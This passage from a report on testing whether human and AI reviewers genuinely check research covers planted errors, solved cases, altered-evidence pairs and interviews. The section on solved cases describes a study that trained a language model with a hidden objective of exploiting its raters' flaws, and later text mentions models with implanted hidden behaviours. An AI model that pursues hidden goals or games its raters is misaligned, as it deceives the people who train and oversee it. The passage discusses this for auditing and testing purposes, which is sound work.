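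An unsupported conclusion is about the worst fault a paper can have for anyone who intends to rely on it, yet these reviewers noticed it no more often than the average major error. Three such reviewers working independently would all miss it 31% of the time.

Most reviewers who missed the unsupported conclusion still recommended rejection or revision. Of the 199 reviewers who gave a verdict, 117 recommended rejection, 67 revision and 15 acceptance. At most about 65 reviewers had noticed that the conclusion was unsupported, so at least about 50 of those who recommended rejection had other reasons. Many of them probably did review the trial's methods properly, but they would have let the conclusion through if the methods had been better. Reviewers who recommended acceptance had found 17% of the major errors, compared with 39% for those who recommended rejection.

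Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested whether training helps reviewers find errors. They randomly assigned 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a medical journal, to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training, and sent each reviewer three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, which they reviewed before training, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training made little difference to how many they found.

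The reviewers most often found biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who rejected a paper had found it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to assume that reviewers will detect most major errors, particularly those about a study's context.

In all three experiments, reviewers found roughly a quarter to a third of the serious errors. Nobody knows how hard they were trying, so the averages may combine careful reviewers with some who barely read the papers. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article critical of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of major errors found in the first BMJ paper. If every reviewer had been equally likely to find any given error, and had found each one independently, the standard deviation would have been no more than about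 1.4. The reviewers therefore probably differed in skill or effort, but we can't tell which from the standard deviation.

### Recent tests of AI reviewers

Researchers now use the same method on AI reviewers, which they can test on hundreds of papers. Some tests use errors already in the papers instead of planted ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 91 errors from 83 published papers and preprints, each acknowledged by the paper's authors. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its complaints matched a known error. Across eight runs, the models rarely found the same error again.

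A year later, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reported much higher figures for 29 of the SPOT errors. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single attempt, and a system that divides each paper into segments and examines them separately found 89.7%. Models have clearly improved, but by less than this comparison suggests. Jayaram and colleagues used only errors in equations and proofs, where o3 had already found 62.6% when given four attempts, and their grader was more lenient about wording. A newer model may also have seen the original authors' retraction notices during training.

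Other researchers insert the errors themselves. For a benchmark called FLAWS, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had language models identify the main claims of machine-learning papers and rewrite passages to undermine those claims. They discarded errors that the model judged too easy or could later find itself, which left about 7% of those written by GPT 5. The final set has 713 papers with one error each. The best model at finding the errors, also GPT 5, included the error in its top ten guesses 39.1% of the time but ranked it first only 9% of the time.

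In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) first planted errors so easy that the models found nearly all of them, so he made a harder set, partly by deleting important information from the papers. The best system then found 71 of 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and all the systems together found 93. He checked only some of the errors and grades by hand.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 preprints and tested twelve systems. The best found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9% of the astrophysics errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 37.3% when given 978 lines of instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues also had every system review clean copies of the papers, and most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. Litvak did not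 measure false positives, and in his test the systems that found more errors also tended to make more comments.

These detection rates depend heavily on how the researchers chose the errors, so none of them measures how good AI reviewers are in general. An organisation that wants to know how well its AI reviewer works should test it on the organisation's own reports, with the reviewer's usual instructions.

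### What a missed error can show

Suppose an organiser plants five errors. A diligent reviewer finds 30% of planted errors and a nominal reviewer finds 5%, perhaps because an error occasionally appears in the summary. Both rates are invented, although the first is close to what the medical journals observed.

| Planted errors found | Diligent reviewer | Nominal reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 77% |
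| One | 36% | 20% |
| Two or more | 47% | 2% |

The first row is the chance of a miss raised to the fifth power, 0.7⁵ for the diligent reviewer and 0.95⁵ for the nominal one. If 10 of an organisation's 100 reviewers are nominal, on average about 8 of them will find nothing, but so will about 15 of the 90 diligent reviewers. A manager who concludes that everyone who scores zero is rubber-stamping will be wrong about two times in three.

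Missing a single planted error is even weaker evidence that a reviewer is nominal. It should move a manager who started at even odds only to a 58% probability. Finding errors is much stronger evidence that the review is real, since a nominal reviewer would rarely find two of the five.

Planting more errors makes the test more accurate. If reviewers must catch at least three of twenty planted errors to pass, about 4% of diligent reviewers would fail and 8% of nominal reviewers would pass. But it could take months to slip twenty errors into a reviewer's normal work without arousing suspicion. Putting several in one report is quicker but less informative than the calculation suggests, because a reviewer in a hurry that day may miss them all.

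An inadequate reviewer might find only 5% of planted errors, as a nominal one might, so even twenty errors aren't enough to distinguish the two. To tell them apart, the organiser can add some faults that almost anyone who reads the report would see. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors at three levels of severity, and the blatant ones included percentages that add up to more than 100 and an abstract that contradicts the paper. If 90% of readers and 5% of non-readers notice each such fault, the chance of missing two is 1% for a reader and 90% for a non-reader. A reviewer who finds the blatant faults but misses the subtle ones probably needs training or a different assignment.

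The organiser should first try the blatant faults on colleagues who have agreed to read the report carefully. Biased randomisation is a well-known flaw in trials, and many of the BMJ reviewers still missed it.

### Why planted errors rarely resemble a wrong conclusion

Researchers mostly plant or collect errors that they can locate and define. Of the 91 errors in SPOT, 82 are faulty equations or proofs, duplicated figures, or data that differ between parts of a paper. Only two concern experimental design. Son and colleagues included an error in SPOT only if the paper's authors had admitted it and a reader could identify it from the paper itself. This makes the answer key reliable, but it excludes most disputes about what the results mean. Zubeldia and colleagues also restrict their test to objective errors with a definite location.

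Conclusions often go wrong because they claim somewhat more than the evidence supports. Overstatement is a matter of degree, so *RIGOURATE* (2026), a method for detecting exaggeration in scientific papers, gives each claim a continuous score for how far its wording goes beyond the evidence. Suppose the organiser changes "feature 4217 is active when the model is told to mislead a customer" to "feature 4217 represents intent to deceive". Experts would disagree about whether this is an error or normal shorthand. If the reviewer lets it through, the organiser cannot tell whether they missed the overstatement or thought it acceptable.

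Experts may not agree that a planted error is an error, even when it is a simpler one. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) checked 40 of the errors they had inserted into papers from eight fields. They judged 33 to be valid, two not to be errors and five to be ambiguous. The doubtful ones were mostly changes to numbers and to claims about empirical results. An organiser should therefore have two or three experts confirm each error before using it. Otherwise, a reviewer may lose marks for correctly accepting a passage.

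FLAWS is the closest of these benchmarks to a test of conclusions, because each error is meant to invalidate one of the paper's main claims. In a human check of 59 papers, 53 of the errors inserted by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 57 of those inserted by GPT 5 were valid. Two people separately checked a smaller group of the papers and agreed on whether each error was valid. So models can plant faults in an argument that experts recognise as faults. But Xi and colleagues required every error to be detectable from the text alone. The garbled answers in the refusal experiment would not qualify, because a reader could find them only by opening the output files.

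A neglected rival explanation is harder to plant because it is an omission. Litvak's results suggest that AI reviewers are poor at detecting omissions, since all seven errors that no system found were deletions. In one paper, he had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and none of the systems' reviews mentioned that some might be unreported.

An organiser can get closer to a real wrong conclusion by changing the experiment instead of the text. For the refusal experiment, the organiser could look for a component whose removal garbles the model's answers, run the experiment honestly and conclude, as before, that the component produces refusals. Clara would find the fault, while Anna and Boris would not. (Giving reviewers versions of one report with different results, and comparing their verdicts, is a separate test.)

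### Solved cases

The modified refusal experiment works because the organiser knows something about the network that the reviewer doesn't. A solved case is a research question whose answer the organiser knows and the reviewer doesn't, so the organiser can also judge the reviewer's verdict on the conclusion. Organisers can obtain solved cases in several ways.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a language model to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit supposed flaws in the automated raters used to train such models. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong because it had learned that the raters scored recipes higher if they contained chocolate. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model in an "auditing game". Three teams found the objective.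 The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not.

This tested investigators, but an organisation could use the same model to test reviewers. It would collect reports from several investigations, some with the right answer and some with a plausible wrong one, and ask the reviewer to judge each report. With five right and five wrong reports, a nominal reviewer who approves everything gets five correct. Someone who decides each report by coin toss has about a 1% chance of getting nine or more correct. Because the wrong reports come from people or AI agents who were trying to be right, their faults are more natural than planted ones.

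Interpretability researchers can build a network whose mechanism they know. Tracr, released by Lindner and colleagues in 2023, converts a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. These networks are somewhat artificial. In *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues instead trained small transformers so that their internal computation follows a chosen circuit and the other components do not affect the output. Researchers could give a reviewer an explanation of such a network that names the wrong component, supported by the usual graphs. The artificial data on which Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders could serve the same purpose.

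The third source is finished research that the reviewer has not seen. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed projects that are too recent to be in an AI system's training data. An organisation may already have suitable projects in its files. Suppose a team concluded in March that a new training method had made a model more honest, then found in May that the model had only become more likely to decline questions. The organiser can give the March report to a reviewer who doesn't know about the May finding. The error in the report is real rather than invented, and competent people believed the conclusion.

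The answer to a solved case is only as reliable as the later work that established it, and there may not be many such cases. Reviewers may also hear the answer from colleagues, and an AI reviewer with access to the organisation's files could find the May report. The organiser should restrict the AI reviewer's access to those files and check afterwards which ones it opened.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose tasks that an expert can judge easily but a non-expert can't. The expert supplies the answer, and the organiser tests whether a non-expert can reach it with a particular tool or procedure. These tasks are easier to collect and useful for comparing ways of reviewing, but they may reveal little about faults that experts themselves would miss.

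### Whether skill on solved cases carries over

An organisation wants to know how well its reviewers do on questions that nobody has answered yet. It can't directly measure whether the skill they show on tests carries over to those questions, because it can't judge their performance on them. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about training AI agents.

Skill at reviewing solved cases may carry over to open questions, since asking to see the model's answers, comparing a feature with random ones and testing a rival explanation help with both. But solved cases may be easier. Somebody chose or built them to have a clear answer, whereas an open question may turn out to be badly posed. Research that was settled within a few months was probably easier to settle than research that is still in dispute. The reviewer may also guess that the case is a test and look harder than usual.

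The way researchers create a case also affects how hard it is to solve. *AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. AI investigators found the behaviour more easily in models that had learned it from artificial documents than in models that had learned it from demonstrations. A good score on implanted behaviour may therefore not carry over to behaviour that nobody implanted.

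An organisation can at least check whether skill carries over from one kind of solved case to another. If the reviewers who do well on small built networks do no better than others on finished research, there is little reason to expect their skill to help with open questions. If they do better, there is more reason to expect it, though still no proof. The organisation can also save its reviewers' verdicts on open questions and score them on the few questions that later work settles.

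Poor results are easier to interpret than good ones. A reviewer who approves wrong explanations of a small network with a known circuit is unlikely to do better with a large network that nobody understands. Rejecting those explanations shows a skill the reviewer would need for the large network, but that skill may not be enough.

### Withdrawing the test items

The people running the test have to remove every test item from the research record after the reviewer gives a verdict and before anyone else can rely on it. Otherwise, a planted error that the reviewer misses becomes an approved false conclusion.

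According to Gizmodo, a Canadian children's health journal admitted that 138 case reports it had published since 2000 were fictional. The reports were not tests of reviewers, but they show how widely invented material can spread. By the time of the correction, other medical articles had cited at least 61 of them as fact, 218 times in all.

An organisation's internal record needs the same care, particularly if AI agents search it for earlier findings. Before the test starts, the organiser should give a list of the test items to someone outside the review team who can stop them from being published or used in a decision. Afterwards, the organiser should tell the reviewer what the fault was, remove the report from shared folders and search indexes, and check whether anyone has copied or cited it. No test item should be used as evidence for a real decision to release a model. The organiser should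 also permanently label or delete any models trained to have hidden behaviours, because a colleague might otherwise use one in an ordinary experiment.

Withdrawal also keeps a test usable. Litvak published his papers and errors so that others could check and copy the method. He accepts that this ends their value as a benchmark, because reviewers and future models can now look up the answers. An organisation that wants to reuse a solved case next year has to keep the answer out of staff communications and its AI reviewers' training data.

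## Changing the evidence to see whether the verdict changes

In the altered-evidence test, an organiser prepares two versions of a report with the same conclusion. One keeps the original evidence, and in the other the evidence is changed so that it no longer supports the conclusion. Different reviewers receive each version. If they approve both about equally often, their approval probably doesn't depend on the evidence that changed. The test requires neither a planted error that experts agree is an error nor a solved case with a known answer, and research conclusions often come with neither.

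Changing the evidence can test a reviewer even when nobody knows whether the conclusion is true. If switching off random features reduces lying as much as switching off feature 4217 does, the experiment gives no reason to think that feature 4217 helps the model lie, and a competent reviewer should refuse to approve a report that relies on that experiment.

### Making the two versions

Suppose the report on feature 4217 now claims only that the feature contributes to lying when the model is told to mislead a customer. Its main evidence is that switching the feature off lowers the rate of lying by 30 points, while none of 99 similarly active random features lowers it by more than five. The organiser could proceed as follows:

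1. Identify the evidence that the conclusion cannot do without.
2. Remove, reverse or replace that evidence. For example, delete the comparison with random features, or make lying more common when feature 4217 is off.
3. Change the tables and data files to match, but leave the conclusion alone. Keep the length and style the same, and make some harmless edits to the intact version too, so that signs of editing don't give the altered one away.
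4. Decide in advance what counts as approval, for instance whether "approve with minor changes" does.
5. Assign the versions at random and let no reviewer see both, because anyone who compared them would spot the change.
6. Compare the approval rates.

For a claim about what a feature represents, the replacement can be the best feature from a copy of the network with random weights. That feature may respond only to the word "conceal", but a reviewer who reads only the percentages will probably approve it. This replacement would not work for the switching-off experiment, because a network with random weights can't write a lie.

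Unlike a planted-error test, this test gives reviewers credit for refusing the altered version even if they don't name the fault. This avoids arguments about whether a vague comment counts as finding the fault, but the organiser learns less about why the reviewer refused.

### The same idea in software testing

Programmers face a similar problem when they cannot tell whether a program's output is correct. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed checking several outputs against one another. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network, which is hard to verify when the network is large. But if every link has the same length in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the program gives 34 one way and 31 the other, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester has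 found a fault without knowing the true distance.

Software engineers use the term "metamorphic relation" for a rule about how a program's output should change when its input changes. In the altered-evidence test, the rule is that reviewers should be less likely to approve a conclusion when its supporting evidence is removed.

Two limits of metamorphic testing also apply to testing a reviewer. *Towards a Complete Metamorphic Testing Pipeline* (2023) notes that a violated relation probably indicates a fault, but a program can satisfy every relation and still be faulty. Likewise, a reviewer who refuses the altered report might miss a subtler weakness in the next one. The paper also notes that a relation may not apply to some inputs. If the original evidence for feature 4217 was already too weak, a good reviewer would refuse both versions, so the matching verdicts would not show whether the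 review was real.

A tester can run a program twice on related inputs, but a human reviewer given a second version of a report remembers the first. The relation therefore holds only on average for human reviewers, over many reports or many people. An AI reviewer that keeps no memory between sessions can review both versions repeatedly.

### Two experiments on journal reviewers

Researchers have used this design on journal reviewers for decades, mostly to look for bias. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, invited 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis* to assess a short manuscript and received 67 reviews. The manuscript described a fictitious experiment on whether rewarding children for solving puzzles makes them less interested in puzzles once the rewards stop. Behaviourist psychologists, whose methods the journal promoted, mostly denied this effect. Mahoney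 kept the introduction and methods identical but swapped the labels on two curves in a graph, so that the data supported the behaviourist view in one version and contradicted it in the other.

Emerson, Leopold and colleagues ran a larger trial in 2008 and 2009 at two orthopaedic journals. They randomly assigned 238 reviewers to one of two versions of a manuscript about a fictitious trial, and 210 returned reviews. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, the manuscript compared a single dose of antibiotics before surgery with the same dose followed by another 24 hours of treatment. One version reported that one regimen was better, and the other reported no clear difference. Both contained the same five planted errors.

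| Outcome | Welcome or positive result | Unwelcome or no-difference result |
|---|---|---|
| Mahoney: average recommendation (0 = reject, 6 = accept) | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Mahoney: rating of identical methods (0–6) | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Mahoney: reviewers who noticed an accidental error | 25% | 71% |
| Emerson: reviewers who recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Emerson: average score for identical methods | 8.24 | 7.53 |
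| Emerson: planted errors found, out of five | 0.41 | 0.85 |

The results affected these reviewers' verdicts, so they were not rubber-stamping. But the direction of the result should not have mattered, because a well-run trial deserves publication whichever way it comes out. Leopold told Science News that he had chosen a question on which either answer would be equally likely to affect patient care. The reviewers of the positive version also found fewer than half as many errors as the others, which suggests that they examined a result less closely when they liked it.

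Because of a typing mistake, Mahoney's manuscript said that the experimenters had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. The percentages imply that 3 of 12 reviewers noticed the error when the results were welcome and 10 of 14 when they were unwelcome. That difference is only just significant (p ≈ 0.047), and Mahoney had not planned the comparison. His other groups don't fit the pattern well. Among reviewers given ambiguous data, 54% noticed the error when the discussion favoured the behaviourist view and 29% when it opposed that view. The trial by Emerson and colleagues is much better evidence that unwelcome results attract more scrutiny.

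The ambiguous versions are closer to a true altered-evidence test. The data in them did not clearly support either side, but half of them came with a discussion that claimed support for the behaviourist view and half with one that claimed the opposite. The average recommendation fell to about 1 out of 6, and the direction of the discussion made no significant difference. So these reviewers did respond when the evidence became too weak for a firm conclusion. (The comparison isn't perfect, because the versions with clear results had no discussion section.)

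The written reviews would not have revealed the bias. One reader of the welcome version wrote "I find little to criticize", while a reader of the unwelcome one began "There are so many problems with this paper". Either comment might have seemed reasonable to someone who did not know that both versions described the methods in exactly the same words.

### Adding a pair that should get the same verdict

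Verdicts can change for bad reasons, so the organiser needs a second pair of versions that differ only in something irrelevant. Reviewers should approve both versions in this pair equally often.

For feature 4217, the organiser could change the team's name on the first page or correct the grammar. A more demanding comparison would use two well-supported reports, one concluding that the feature contributes to lying and the other that it doesn't. A reviewer who approves the first more often probably prefers positive findings. This comparison is particularly important if the altered versions in the main test report a null result. In the trial by Emerson and colleagues, a preference for positive results was enough to produce a gap of 17 points between papers that deserved the same verdict.

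The language of a manuscript can also affect how reviewers judge it. Povl Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal*, told Science News about an experiment in which Scandinavian reviewers received the same paper either in English or in their own language. They rated the English version stronger and missed more of its planted errors. Veeva's *testing for the presence of authorship bias in peer review* describes a plan to test the effect of reputation in a similar way. Some reviewers would see the names of well-known authors on a fabricated manuscript, and others would see none.

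The usual size of these biases is less clear. Discover's *do peer reviewers prefer significant results* reports that a more recent experiment with dummy submissions found a real but not huge preference for significant results, and that earlier experiments of this kind generally found larger effects. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* examined real submissions to medical journals and found that the adjusted odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results. The 95% interval ran from 0.87 to 1.96, which is compatible with both no bias and nearly double the odds. An organisation should therefore measure the effect among its own reviewers instead of using a figure from a journal.

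### AI reviewers and broken reasoning

Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested AI reviewers with both kinds of pair in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. They had a language model extract the results, the conclusions drawn from them and the main findings from each of 133 accepted papers in AI and language processing. The model then broke one of the links between them. For example, it turned a correlation into a causal claim, removed a condition, or weakened a result without changing the conclusion that depended on it. This produced 391 altered versions. Another 540 versions had only harmless edits, such as British spelling, passive sentences, small typing errors or a different layout.

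They tested twelve AI reviewing set-ups and compared each one's review of the original paper with its reviews of the edited versions. They measured the overall score, the share of positive comments and the number of comments about soundness. The damaging edits did not have a significantly larger effect than the harmless ones on any of these measures for any of the set-ups.

A result like this could also mean that the test was not sensitive enough to detect anything. To check, Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial reviewer that paraphrased an existing review and, whenever the reasoning was broken, added a comment about the fault and lowered the score. The test detected this easily. On average, the artificial reviewer's reactions to damaging and harmless edits differed by 1.7 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the most responsive real system. An organisation can copy this check by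 adding a few invented reviews in which the reviewer always notices the alteration.

But the artificial reviewer reacted every time, so the check gives little evidence about whether the test would detect a system that reacts only occasionally. The edits were also small. In one paper, a consistency score in a table changed from 0.907 to 0.807, and a careful person might have noticed the change and still given the same overall score. Three human annotators judged that about 90% of the edits harmed the paper's soundness, but they often disagreed about this. No human experts reviewed the altered papers, so nobody knows how much their scores would have changed.

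The systems, which included GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, are also old, and the newer models that Zubeldia and colleagues tested found many planted errors. The test should therefore be repeated before its results are applied to current AI reviewers. The finding about harmless edits may hold for longer. Even when only the spelling or layout changed, the original and new reviews shared between 27% and 57% of their points, depending on the system. An organiser who compared one review of the intact paper with one of the altered paper could easily mistake this variation for a response to the changed evidence.

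### How much a small test can prove

Suppose an organisation gives two reviewers 40 reports each, on different features, of which 20 are intact and 20 are altered.

| Reviewer | Intact reports approved | Altered reports approved | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 of 20 (95%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 5 points | −11 to 21 points |
| B | 17 of 20 (85%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 55 points | 30 to 80 points |

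The intervals come from the usual formula for a difference between two proportions:

gap ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

For A, the expression under the root is 0.95 × 0.05/20 + 0.90 × 0.10/20, or about 0.0069. Its square root is 0.083, and multiplying by 1.96 gives about 16 points on either side of 5. (This formula is rough when approval rates are close to 100%. Newcombe's method, which suits small samples better, gives −15 to 26.)

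B almost certainly responds to something that differs between the versions. A may not respond at all, or the alteration may lead A to refuse as many as one in five of the altered reports, so the test can't prove that A is indifferent to the evidence. If A's approval rates stayed the same, the organisation would need about 210 reports of each kind to rule out a gap of more than 10 percentage points.

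The small test is still useful. A approved 18 reports that did not support their conclusions, which is worrying whatever the reason. B's gap is 50 points larger than A's, with an interval of roughly 20 to 80, so A clearly responds less than B to these alterations. We can't tell from the figures whether A didn't look or looked and missed the problem.

The second pair is needed to tell whether B's result reflects careful reading. Suppose the altered reports all contain null results, and B also approves 17 of 20 well-supported positive reports but only 8 of 20 well-supported null ones. These approval rates should be equal, but they differ by 45 points, so most of the original 55-point gap may come from a dislike of null results.

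*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) gives a real example of a small difference that does not prove indifference. The experiment also resembles swapping in output from a random network. It asked 1,058 people recruited online to guess the ages of faces in photographs, and most saw an AI model's guess first. Some also saw a map of the parts of the picture that had supposedly influenced the model. The maps came from the model itself, from a model trained on misleading data, or from a random process that highlighted the background.

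The random maps did not significantly reduce participants' trust in the model, which Chu and colleagues measured by how close participants' guesses were to the model's, although participants rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for how clear and reasonable they were, compared with 5.37 for the real ones. But given the interval for trust, the random maps could have moved guesses up to 1.48 years further from the model's, which they acknowledge could be a sizeable effect. The participants were also not experts and spent only about six seconds on each picture, so the experiment is weak evidence about how researchers would review a report.

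### How large the alteration must be

If the alteration is too subtle, competent reviewers will miss it and seem to be reviewing only nominally, and if it is too obvious, even someone who skims will catch it and seem careful. Using alterations of several sizes avoids having to guess the right one. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors that ranged from subtle to blatant, and every capable AI reviewer found more of them as severity increased. The strongest systems found 57–73% of the subtle errors, while two small open models found fewer than 5% even of the blatant ones.

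For feature 4217, the organiser could make three versions of the evidence. Typical random features would lower the rate of lying by 2 points in the first, 15 in the second and 30 in the third, the same drop as feature 4217 produces. A reviewer who weighs the evidence should be less willing to approve each successive version. Approval rates of 85%, 60% and 30% would be convincing, partly because it is hard to think of an irrelevant preference that would produce such a steady decline.

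The altered evidence must also be necessary to the conclusion. Dycke and Gurevych assume that every result linked to a conclusion is needed to support it, but real reports often contain more evidence than their conclusions need. If three separate experiments show that feature 4217 contributes to lying, a reviewer may reasonably still approve the report after one of them fails. In that case, the organiser should alter all three or pick another report.

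Where the alteration appears also matters, because altering different places in different reports shows how deeply each person reads. In the refusal experiment from the start of this report, the organiser could change the result in the summary, the percentages in the data, or the model's answers. Even a hurried reader might object to a summary that reports no effect. Boris would catch wrong percentages because he recomputes them, but only Clara would notice garbled answers.

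As with planted errors, the organiser should first try the altered version on experts who have agreed to read it closely. Ten refusals out of ten would be encouraging, but the true refusal rate among such experts could still be as low as about 70%.

### Deception, cost and trust

The most obvious objection is that the test involves deceiving people who are giving their time in good faith. When Mahoney told his 67 reviewers that the manuscript was fictitious, 57 replied to a questionnaire. Of these, 13 reacted negatively, mainly to the deception, and most of the others were surprised, curious or approving. Some of the ten who did not reply may have been the angriest.

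Asking for consent in advance answers much of this objection. Emerson and colleagues warned reviewers that a test manuscript might arrive during the year and let them opt out, without revealing which manuscript it was. But careless reviewers may be the most likely to opt out. An employer could make such tests a normal part of the job, but should then tell reviewers clearly how it will use the results.

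Some versions of the test need no invented research. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in which 838 reviewers of real manuscripts at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* were randomly assigned to see or not see the authors' declarations of conflicts of interest. An organisation could similarly withhold one real experiment from some reviewers and see whether they ask for it, provided that someone reviews the complete report before anyone relies on it.

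The organiser can also tell reviewers that half the reports in a batch have altered evidence. They will probably read more closely than usual, so the batch will show what they can detect rather than how they normally review. If A's gap rises from 5 points to 60 in this batch, A can detect the alterations but normally doesn't look. If the gap stays near 5, A's reviews are probably inadequate rather than nominal.

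The time the test takes is a more serious problem. Mahoney reports that many of his reviewers worked hard on a worthless manuscript. One review was almost 2,000 words long, and another reviewer calculated an analysis of variance by hand on the invented data. Inside an organisation, the intact reports need review anyway, so only the time spent on altered ones is lost. But if one report in twenty is altered and a reviewer handles four reports a week, that reviewer will take nearly two years to review 20 altered ones. Ten reviewers together would reach 20 in ten weeks, so with human reviewers the test suits a team better than a single person. AI reviewers are much easier to test individually, because they can review hundreds of versions in a day.

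Finally, reviewers who know that some reports are altered may stop trusting their colleagues, or may refuse anything unusual in case it is a trap. The second reaction will show up as a lower approval rate for intact reports. The organiser can limit the damage by getting the authors' permission, revealing and withdrawing each altered report promptly, and showing reviewers their own results before managers see any. The organiser can also publish only team averages at first. With 20 altered reports per team, each person would review too few to justify blaming anyone.

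## Asking the reviewer to explain and to predict

An altered-evidence test takes dozens of reviews to reveal much about one person. An organisation that doubts a single approval can question the reviewer instead. In a reconstruction interview, the reviewer explains the argument without consulting the report. In a forecasting test, the reviewer predicts the results of follow-up experiments that nobody has run.

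### Explaining the work without the report

The interviewer takes the report away and asks the reviewer to explain how the evidence leads to the conclusion, to name the weakest step, and to say what would overturn the conclusion. The interview should happen within a few days of the verdict, because even careful reviewers forget.

Suppose the reviewer approved the original report on feature 4217, whose abstract gives the conclusion and the main percentages.

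| Question | Could the abstract supply the answer? | What a reviewer who did the work might say |
|---|---|---|
| What does the report conclude? | Yes | The feature represents intent to deceive, and monitoring it would reveal deception |
| How much did lying fall when the agent switched the feature off? | Yes | From 80% of test questions to 50% |
| What are the limitations? | Mostly, since "only one model" suits almost any report | All the deception was on instruction |
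| Why did the agent study this feature? | Partly | It separated the transcripts best out of 16,000, so some of the separation may be luck |
| How do the two sets of transcripts differ, apart from the lying? | No | Only the deceptive ones contain an instruction to conceal faults |
| Which step is weakest? | No | The step from "active when told to deceive" to "intent" |
| What would overturn the conclusion? | No | The feature being just as active when the model honestly explains a fraud |
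| What would happen to the 6% if the honest transcripts also contained the word "conceal"? | No | It would jump if the feature responds to the word |

The last question changes a detail of the experiment, which makes it hard to answer from memory. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) gives a historical example of why such questions are useful. In the 1690s, somebody asked Isaac Newton which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. He calculated the right answer, but his explanation would have produced wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem. An interviewer who asked only about the original problem would not have noticed the flaw.

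The wording of the questions matters too. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts do it, and that "How does this work?" can mean either. A reviewer asked this may answer only that the experiment shows the feature drives lying. It is better to ask the reviewer to give every step from the transcripts to the conclusion and explain why each follows from the one before.

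The interviewer should write down acceptable answers beforehand, using the list of checks that the conclusion needs. It also helps to ask the same questions of a colleague who has read only the abstract. If the colleague answers a question as well as the reviewer does, the reviewer's answer isn't evidence of having read past the abstract.

Interviewing the three reviewers from the start of this report about the refusal experiment would probably reveal how their reviews differed. Anna could repeat the summary and little else. Boris could describe the calculation in detail, but might say that the weakest point was the small number of requests. Clara would say that the conclusion depends on the answers still being fluent. Boris's answers would suggest that his review was inadequate rather than nominal, which nobody could tell from the log of his four hours.

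A good interview doesn't prove that the original review was real. The reviewer may have read the report properly only after hearing about the interview, so interviews should be held at short notice. A reviewer may also understand a fault and approve the work anyway because a manager wants it approved. And some people explain themselves badly under questioning, especially in a second language, so a poor interview is a reason to look at the reviewer's notes before drawing conclusions.

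### Why confidence is a poor guide

It would be quicker to ask reviewers how well they understood the work. But people tend to think they understand how things work in more depth than they do, an error that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
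2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. They had overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. This is a problem for interpretability, where most conclusions are about mechanisms. A reviewer who is rightly sure of the percentages may be too sure of what the feature does.

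The interviewer should score the explanation itself. Asking reviewers to rate their own understanding before and after the interview is a weaker way to measure the illusion, because a large fall in the rating might come from modesty or habit. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing, such as how a zipper works, also made people report knowing less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. They also point out that people often give a higher rating the first time than the second, even if nothing happens in between.

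Most of these experiments tested people on household devices and natural phenomena, but researchers have also reported the illusion in experts. Shiffrin and colleagues argue that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, particularly when a model predicts well. One of the nine forms they list applies directly to review: people who receive an explanation assume that it is complete and that whoever gave it understands the matter. They rely mainly on argument and examples, though, and do not measure how common the problem is.

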